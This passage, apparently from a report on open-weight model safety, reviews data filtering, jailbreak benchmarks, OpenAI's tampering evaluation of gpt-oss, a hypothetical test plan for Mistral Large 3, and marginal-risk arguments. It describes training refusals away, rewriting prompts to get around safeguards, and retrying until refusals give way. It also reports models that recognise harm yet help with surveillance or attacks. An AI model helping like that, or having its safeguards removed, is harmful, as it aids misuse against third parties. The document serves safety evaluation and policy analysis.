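The earlier example of a model answering questions about biological threats from a supplied paper comes from the same study. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt contained the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped this, but none of the protected models withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract.

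How much this matters depends on what the user already has. Someone who has found the right paper can read it without a model, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model would add little. But a paper can be hard for an amateur to follow, and a model could explain it or connect it with others. Finding the right paper may also take some knowledge of biology. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has directly tested whether large models also search a field better when they know it.

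Filtering training data is also a poor way to change a model's behaviour. In earlier experiments, some models trained without toxic and other harmful text were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model that had never seen dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it maliciously.

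O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. Being rude or agreeing to help with a crime takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. Detailed knowledge of virology comes from a few documents, and a developer can remove most of them. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the Financial Times' tests. Filtering might keep a model from learning how to make a weapon, but it would do much less to stop the abusive stories.

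Filtering training data has had mixed results even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it had little effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a narrow topic within it, perhaps because a model can work out the narrow topic from what it knows about related ones. Cybersecurity knowledge may be even harder to filter, since defending a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

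None of this shows how well Gemma 3 would resist retraining. O'Brien and colleagues include Google's report among several in which developers mention filtering but don't specify precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. The experimental models were also far weaker than Gemma. They were trained on 550 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Google used for its smallest Gemma 3 model.

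A developer also has to filter its data before training. Mistral made the Ministral family by shrinking a larger model, and any dangerous knowledge in that model could have survived the process. Removing it properly might have meant starting again from the larger model's pretraining data.

### Does missing knowledge explain the resistance?

The 10,000-step result comes from the people who built the defence, and results of this kind have often held up poorly in outside tests. Rosati and colleagues ran their own tests on the models from *Deep Ignorance* and dispute the usual explanation for the result. In runs of 293 steps, they found that the filtered model's slower learning depended partly on the numerical form of its weights. They could close the gap in accuracy on the training questions without first teaching the filtered model anything.

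They also show with very simple models that knowledge and learning speed can come apart. Imagine a model with a single weight, which starts at zero. One harmful example, whose answer is either +1 or −1, moves the weight a tenth of the way towards that answer. Twenty harmless examples with the answer 0 then each shrink it by a tenth. If the harmful answer was +1, the weight ends at

0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.012

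The model's output is now close to zero, and relearning the harmful answer takes almost as long as learning it for the first time. But anyone with access to the weight can still read the exact answer from its sign. Rosati and colleagues also construct the opposite case, a model whose internal output contains no information about the forbidden answers but which can learn them in one step.

The proof convincingly shows that a developer can't guarantee a model will be slow to learn a subject just because that subject was removed from its training data. The experiment is weaker evidence that filtering doesn't work. It was much shorter than the original attack, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to those runs. The filtered model also did somewhat worse on new questions even after it had caught up on the training questions, scoring 54% against 60% for the unfiltered model. That difference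 is uncertain because each model had only three runs.

Experiments on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, give more support to filtering. *Deep Ignorance* covers only one size of model, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers several, from 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modelling viral proteins without damaging their other abilities. Restoring the lost ability took more effort in larger models. If that also holds for language models, filtering should work better on the large models that worry people most, but Mistral Large 3 is more than 200 times the size of the largest protein model tested.

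Developers may also be able to do more than leave dangerous text out of the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for a dangerous subject. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone before it could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered one. The method also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to learn from, though this trade-off improved in larger models. The study measured how well models predict medical papers, not whether they give useful medical advice, so the real protection could be larger or smaller than the 20-fold figure suggests.

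O'Brien and colleagues also tested a simpler idea. They tried to teach the models wrong facts by adding documents with false information about biological threats to the last part of training. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the real test. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Models that nobody has altered

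Many people use open-weight models without modifying them, so the models' original refusals still matter. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight unmodified open-weight models for MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. They chose the models mainly by recent downloads and gave each one 264 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harm, both in plain form and in versions rewritten to get around its training.

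The eight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the rate rose by about 21 percentage points. If the overall average counts all eight models equally, the average rate for the five larger ones hardly changed. Three of those five gave unsafe answers less often when the requests were rewritten. Maple and colleagues warn that this could mean real robustness, or that the models failed to understand the rewritten text or refused it because it looked odd. Eight models are also too few to show that size explains the difference.

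The 11% figure probably overstates how often these models answer harmful requests in general. Maple and colleagues used only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in an earlier test. They also found that the AI systems judging the answers tended to mark safe ones as unsafe.

The subject of a request can matter more than the choice of model. Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios for each of seven subjects and gave them to five open-weight models. Each scenario had one version that asked the model to analyse a harm and another that asked for help in causing it. Each model answered every version three times, which produced 4,200 responses in total.

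| Subject | Requests for help that received harmful guidance | Cases where the model recognised the harm but also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour abuse | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The last column shows that in 79% of cases, a model that could explain what was wrong with a surveillance scheme also helped to design it. This suggests that ignorance isn't the main reason models help with surveillance.

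Individual models varied even more. Llama 3.3 70B gave no harmful guidance on environmental crime, while Mistral Nemo 12B helped with every request about surveillance. Gemma 3 27B, the only model in the study from the four 2025 families, helped with 8% of trafficking requests and 93% of surveillance requests, and its overall average was 44.3%. A company that tested Gemma on trafficking alone would greatly underestimate how often it helps with harmful requests.

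The subjects with the lowest rates tend to have dedicated criminal laws and agencies that enforce them. Perhaps the training data contains more refusals and warnings about acts that are clearly crimes. But Bugaud noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and lists several other explanations. Some surveillance requests also concerned activities that are legal in many places, such as monitoring employees, and people disagree about whether a model should refuse those.

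The study has other weaknesses. Bugaud ran compressed 4-bit copies with no system prompt, so the full models might behave a little differently. The answers were judged mainly by Gemma 3 itself. A second model checked 140 of them and agreed with almost 95% of the decisions about whether they were harmful, which makes serious bias less likely. Under a stricter definition of harmful guidance, the rate fell to 56.7% for surveillance and 1.7% for trafficking, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the definition used.

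### What is known about the 2025 models

Results for one version of a model are a poor predictor of results for the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that each generation of Gemma would answer.

| Generation | Attacks the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9% |

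Gemma 3 refused less than Gemma 2, reversing the trend in the first two results. Not every answer was harmful. Gemma 1 failed to refuse 59.4% of the attacks, but only 21.3% of all attacks produced a response that the judge considered harmful.

For the same reason, Mistral Nemo's poor results are weak evidence about Mistral 3. Nemo is an older model of a different size. The smaller Mistral 3 models have had some outside testing. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of text and images about risks specific to Korean culture, tests the 8B and 14B versions of Ministral 3 alongside Gemma 3 12B and 27B.

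*The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports the one published comparison of MiniMax M2 with other models, a test by Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risks. M2 gave safe responses more than 99% of the time and resisted every attempt to get around its training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 resisted 42% of those attempts and one of Alibaba's Qwen models resisted 32%, so the test was hard enough to show differences between models.

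But Holistic AI used only about 300 prompts per model, and some of them were harmless. If half were attempts to get around the training, M2's perfect score would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Kerravala doesn't say whether the testers ran the downloaded weights or used a hosted service, which could have had its own filters. He also recommends Holistic AI's platform to companies that use such models.

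The test covered M2 answering prompts, not acting as an agent. The *MiniMax Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists no internal safety evaluations or outside testing for the company's own agent. That agent runs on MiniMax's servers, so it may have protections that people who download M2 don't get, but the index found none.

The research literature seems to contain no independent safety tests of Mistral Large 3 or Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA's account of Nano's refusal training and Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 don't replace such tests. A company that wants to know how safe the models are will have to test them itself, ideally using the exact copy it plans to use.

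## Testing a model after deliberate modification

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do after a capable user had removed its refusals and trained it to be better at a harmful task. This is harder to measure than how often the model refuses harmful requests, which a company can find out by testing its own copy.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate what gpt-oss-120b could do if deliberately modified, before releasing it in August 2025. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals away and gave the model extra training in biology, it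 scored higher than the experts. A model that knew no biology would also have scored 0, so the researchers could not tell ignorance from refusal by the first score alone.

### The parts of a tampering evaluation

A tampering evaluation measures what a model can do after testers deliberately modify it. The result depends on six choices, which the table lists along with what OpenAI chose.

| Part | What the testers have to decide | OpenAI's choice for gpt-oss |
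|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who modifies the model | A skilled group with good training software that couldn't build such a model from scratch |
| Budget | How much they can spend | A seven-figure sum in dollars for computing |
| Permitted changes | What they may do | Further training, a web browser, a command line, repeated attempts |
| Task | What they want the model to do | Answer biology questions, fix laboratory procedures, break into computer systems |
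| Comparison models | What else they could use | OpenAI's closed model o3 and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba |
| Decision threshold | Which result would count against release | "High" capability under OpenAI's own safety policy |

OpenAI assumed a fairly strong attacker, whereas a developer can get a reassuring result by assuming a weak one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that run would cost $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the assumed attacker's budget. The assumed attacker may therefore be limited more by expertise and data than by computing power.

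### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

The researchers then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version practised using a web browser and learned from public and internal datasets. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they gave it extra practice at that.

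The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. They gave it a command line and a browser but blocked websites that contained the solutions. They published only an outline of the training and didn't release the modified models.

### How the modified models scored

The biology version did well on written knowledge and worse on practical laboratory problems.

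| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people rarely write down | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
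| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

In its own biology tests, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser and extra training but gave neither to the open-weight models it was compared with. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models. This means gpt-oss's lead over them is probably smaller than it looks.

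Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. On professional-level challenges, the modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The modified model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as spending too long on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

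An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here P(k) is the share of challenges the model solves within k attempts, p is its success rate per attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That many would be feasible for someone looking for flaws in public code on their own computer, but probably not for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

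The model card differs from the paper on two small points. It ranks o3 first on the multiple-choice test, and it reports that no model completed a simulated attack even with hints, while Wallace and colleagues mention some success with hints. The differences may be because the paper covers a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card covers the released one.

### From the scores to the decision

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified gpt-oss stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

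OpenAI also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing model came close to matching the new one. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

Much of this reasoning depends on o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model should be too. But METR (2025), an AI evaluation non-profit that reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. The case that gpt-oss was below High therefore relied heavily on this test.

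METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't use gpt-oss's published scores to check whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

METR, SecureBio and a third outside expert, Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. The review improved the study, for example by prompting OpenAI to add a test based on procedures not available online.

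As a reviewer, however, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. It removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says this didn't change its conclusions.

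### What later users could add

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* that the tests don't rule out High capability. He describes OpenAI's attempt to bring out the model's abilities as low to moderate effort, and puts the chance that gpt-oss meets the threshold at about 25%. He guesses the release will cause roughly 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He still tentatively supports it because he thinks it will save more lives in the longer term, and he expects it to help safety researchers.

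Those figures are one person's guesses, and some replies suggest the danger is smaller. One commenter thinks gpt-oss is much weaker in practice than its benchmark scores imply. Another, who has worked in a laboratory, points out that written tests don't measure manual skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They also acknowledge that they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining text. METR notes that OpenAI's study didn't consider a biology start-up that might spend far more than OpenAI's assumed attacker on retraining the model for legitimate research, then publish the result. Others could then build on that work for free.

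People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Much of what went wrong in the cybersecurity tests looks fixable with better software. For example, a program that tracked time limits and reminded the model of unfinished leads could prevent some failures. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems that divide a task among several agents outperformed a single agent with basic tools.

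OpenAI did try a few improvements of this kind. It had the model choose the best of several next steps, and separately trained it on successful attempts by a stronger model. Neither raised its cybersecurity scores by more than four percentage points. In biology, having several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help. These results are some evidence against large, easy gains, but they cover only methods OpenAI knew about in 2025. Casper and colleagues report that in other research, training a model on a few examples and letting it reason for longer brought significant gains over its advertised abilities. They call such hidden room for improvement a "capability overhang" and say researchers don't understand it well for open-weight models.

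The comparison models can also change quickly. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the tests were under way, and OpenAI found them competitive with it. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, it would have had a weaker case that the release added little. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them looking like a large step.

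The best closed models have advanced even further. In April 2026, pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. A developer's promise to stay below the best closed model set a fairly strict limit in 2025, but the same promise now would allow a much more dangerous release.

### Unsolved measurement problems

Casper and colleagues found no developer besides OpenAI that had reported a tampering evaluation, perhaps partly because there is no agreed method for doing one.

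One difficulty is the number of possible attacks. Testing every combination of five learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), four lengths of training, five datasets and three training methods already takes 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs. A defence that holds in 299 of them may fail in the other one, and researchers don't yet know which runs they could safely skip. They also haven't tested merging, pruning or rounding as deliberate attacks on models that developers trained to resist tampering.

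Testers also measure the difficulty of an attack in different units, such as training steps, tokens, computing power or human effort. A count of steps can make an attack sound harder than it is. The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, took less than a day. Casper and colleagues describe two recent toolkits that run a range of attacks on a model, but neither covers every important kind of attack. They worry that without common tests, developers will miss dangers or add superficial safeguards that make the results look good.

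Testing every derivative is even harder. Hugging Face already struggles to find models that break its content rules, and fine-tuning thousands of models to see what they could be made to do would cost far more than running them.

Outsiders can test a published model without the developer's help. Developers of open-weight models that learn from DNA and protein sequences, such as Evo 2, try to prevent misuse by removing dangerous pathogens from the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that researchers from several universities and organisations found that harmful knowledge could persist in the models' hidden layers and that common techniques could recover it, but anyone could already download the weights by then.

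The four developers of the 2025 models have disclosed much less than OpenAI about this kind of risk. Google tested Gemma 4 without external filters but didn't change the weights, so these weren't tampering tests. Mistral's preview of Large 4 comes closer because some testers can see what the model does when it refuses less, but it doesn't show them what further training could add.

### A test plan for Mistral Large 3

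Mistral could have run a fuller test before it published Large 3 in December 2025. The following plan is hypothetical, and its budgets and thresholds are examples.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Both the base and the instruction-tuned version, since Mistral publishes both |
| Small attacker | $20,000, one rented server with eight H100s, low-rank fine-tuning |
| Large attacker | $3 million, fine-tuning of all weights and continued pretraining |
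| Other permitted changes | Merging, a browser, a command line, up to 400 attempts at each cybersecurity task |
| Tasks | At least 320 new questions on faulty laboratory procedures; simulated network attacks; a trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work |
| Comparison | The strongest open-weight models available, modified with the same budgets; novices with only a search engine |
| Threshold | A written rule that outside reviewers receive before the tests begin |

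The budgets are based on the model's size. Low-rank fine-tuning of the 4-bit version of Large 3 fits on one server, which $20,000 would rent for about seven weeks at $2 per processor-hour. Fine-tuning all the weights takes roughly 8 bytes of memory per parameter, or 5,400 GB, which requires at least 68 H100s. The large attacker could rent 1,000 H100s for two months.

The decision should rest on the result for the attacker with the large budget. Few groups could spend that much, but if one of them publishes its modified model, everyone else can get it.

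Mistral should also let the reviewers choose their own methods and publish without its approval. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a partial precedent, in which OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities but SecureBio kept control of the methodology.

For the laboratory questions, let s be the modified model's score, e the statistical error, g an allowance for later improvement and T the threshold. Mistral would then apply this rule:

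- publish if s + e + g is below T
- withhold the weights if s − e is above T
- delay in all other cases

With n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

e = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

A score of 30% on a 52-question test has a margin of error of about 12.5 percentage points, which is too wide to support many conclusions. With 320 questions, the margin falls to about 5 points.

The allowance g is harder to estimate. Mistral could take an older open-weight model and test it twice, once with the tools available when it came out and once with the best current ones. If the model gained 2.5 points over a year and Mistral wanted to allow for two years of progress, g would be 5. T could be 36%, close to the expert score on TroubleshootingBench. With 320 questions, the rule would give these decisions:

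| Score of the modified model | s − e | s + e + g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% | 29.4% | Publish |
| 28% | 23.1% | 37.9% | Delay |
| 45% | 39.5% | 55.5% | Withhold |

If the model scores 28%, Mistral could use the delay to write more questions. Having four times as many would halve the margin of error, and if the score stayed the same, the total would fall to 35.5%, just low enough to publish. But if the score was still rising when the large attacker's money ran out, Mistral should extend the training first, because the model's limit is still unknown.

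Mistral should withhold the weights, even if the written score is 20%, if novices using the modified model do much better in the laboratory than novices using a search engine, or if the model completes a realistic network attack unaided. A comparison with other open-weight models would help readers interpret the results, but Mistral shouldn't use it to raise T, because each developer could then cite the previous release to justify going slightly further.

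If Mistral withheld the weights of Large 3, it could still sell access to the model as a hosted service with filters and monitoring. If it wanted an open version, it could train a new model without the dangerous material and run the same tests on it.

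## Whether another release adds risk when others are already public

When Google published Gemma 3, it argued that one more open model would make little difference because larger and more powerful ones were already available. OpenAI used a similar argument for gpt-oss. Both arguments concern marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one over a series of releases.

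### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

- describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
- establish how large the risk is without open models
- establish what defences already exist
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
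- consider how easily people could improve the defences
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

These steps help researchers avoid blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway. For example, a model may give accurate information about a pandemic pathogen, but this adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

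Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open model. Photoshop had long made fake sexual images possible, but people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone. Such images had already harmed people in several incidents.

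The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks less safe now. Two closed models from April made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has observed since it began tracking this in 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

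### Testing the argument for release

The argument that Google and OpenAI relied on goes roughly like this:

1. People can already download models about as capable as this one.
2. If the developer withholds this model, anyone who wants to misuse it will use one of the others, so withholding it prevents little harm.
3. Publishing the model brings benefits.
4. The developer should therefore publish it.

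Not every developer can argue that comparable models were already public when it released its own. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. NVIDIA could fairly say that people already had a stronger open model, but Moonshot couldn't have said so if K2.6 was the strongest when it came out. A developer that advertises its model as the best open one, as MiniMax did with M2, can't also argue that equally good ones are already available.

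Models with similar overall scores can also differ on the tasks relevant to a particular harm. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on a long simulated attack. A developer therefore has to compare its new model with those already public separately for each kind of harm.

Even a model that is no better at a harmful task can add risk if it is cheaper or easier to run. The expected harm from one kind of misuse is roughly

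harm = number of attempts × success rate × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with an existing model and succeed 5% of the time, or 50 times. A new model has the same success rate but costs so much less that they make 2,000 attempts. They now succeed 100 times, although a test that measured only the success rate would show no difference between the models.

Some models cost much less to use than others. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Small models can also save money because people can use them without renting a server. These savings won't increase every kind of misuse, because computing is a small part of the cost of some crimes.

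The claim about benefits has a similar weakness. If criminals can easily switch to another open model, most hospitals and start-ups can too. A developer that counts only the harm its release adds beyond existing models should count benefits the same way. Otherwise it is comparing the small extra harm of one more model with the total benefit of open models.

A new release can still add benefits when other open models are already public. NVIDIA published most of Nemotron 3 Nano's training data, which researchers couldn't replace by downloading another company's weights. A French ministry that can't use Chinese software for political reasons benefits from Mistral Large 3 even if a Chinese model has higher scores. Competition can also lower prices. But a developer has to show that its own release has benefits like these. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits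 against risks or cover threats nobody has thought of yet, so low marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers sometimes include closed models in the comparison, as OpenAI did with o3. But a closed model's operator can monitor and block its users, though imperfectly, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. When an open model catches up with a closed one, people can for the first time use the same abilities without anyone able to monitor or stop them.

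Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

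This method is lenient toward open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open model to have a higher estimated score, the lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

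Two other problems may make the gap look smaller than it is. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers focus more on improving scores on public benchmarks. Developers of closed models don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't include a model that has too few public results.

AISI looked only at hacking. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those requiring ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. AISI also put them in simulated computer networks, where they had to plan and carry out an attack over many steps. The attack described in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI ran each model on it ten times.

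Other estimates fall in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 based on a separate index of hacking ability.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model or models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | The best available on each day | The best at an earlier date | 4 months on average; 6 under the stricter rule |
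| General ability, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | The best at an earlier date | 6–7 months |

In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag in hacking ability was six to ten months, so it seems to have shrunk. Epoch's October figure isn't evidence that the lag has grown again, because Epoch used different tests and a newer model.

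AISI considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence than its result for short tasks, because it had fewer simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders, so a model that did well in one might fail against a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI didn't try to bring out the open models' full abilities, as a determined attacker would. The models' safeguards rarely interfered with the tests. V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

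A lag in months doesn't measure how much more capable the best closed models are now. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, level with GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 also helped to develop attacks without objecting.

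AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will soon match the closed models of April 2026. If open models do catch up, defenders can use the months before then to find and fix flaws with the best closed models, while attackers still lack an unmonitored equivalent. By this measure, a new open model adds little risk if it only matches the previous one, but a model that closes half the remaining gap with closed models shortens the time defenders have, even if it is weaker than the models people can already rent.

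### The allegation that MiniMax copied Claude

Open models may be close to closed ones in capability partly because their developers trained them on the closed models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Anthropic, the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax collected over 13 million of them.

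Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the companies went through resellers. One reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with ordinary customers' requests. MiniMax's requests concentrated on coding and tool use, skills it also advertises in M2. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

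Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from data attached to the requests and from the computer systems that sent them, and that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with MiniMax and uses the allegation to support its case for limits on selling chips to China. The account is detailed enough to take seriously, but it doesn't name the model MiniMax was training or show that M2 learned from Claude.

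Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method in general, but says these campaigns differ from normal practice because they involved fraud and broke its terms. It also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. That is plausible if the company doing the copying leaves refusals out of the training data, but it could also include them or add refusal training later.

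If the allegation is true, keeping a model's weights private is less effective at containing its abilities than it seems. Some of what Claude could do would have reached the public through another company's open model, without anyone stealing Claude's weights. The baseline for judging new open models would also depend partly on closed developers. If they could stop large-scale copying, open models might fall further behind, and a developer whose open model matched the best closed one would find it harder to argue that its release added no risk.

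### Four small steps

Suppose people who attempt a certain harmful task succeed 5% of the time with the best open model available. Over two years, four companies publish new models that each raise that rate by 3 percentage points. All four have a rule to publish a model only if it adds less than 5 points.

| Model | Success rate | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
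| Best model at the start | 5% | | |
| Model A | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Model B | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Model C | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Model D | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |

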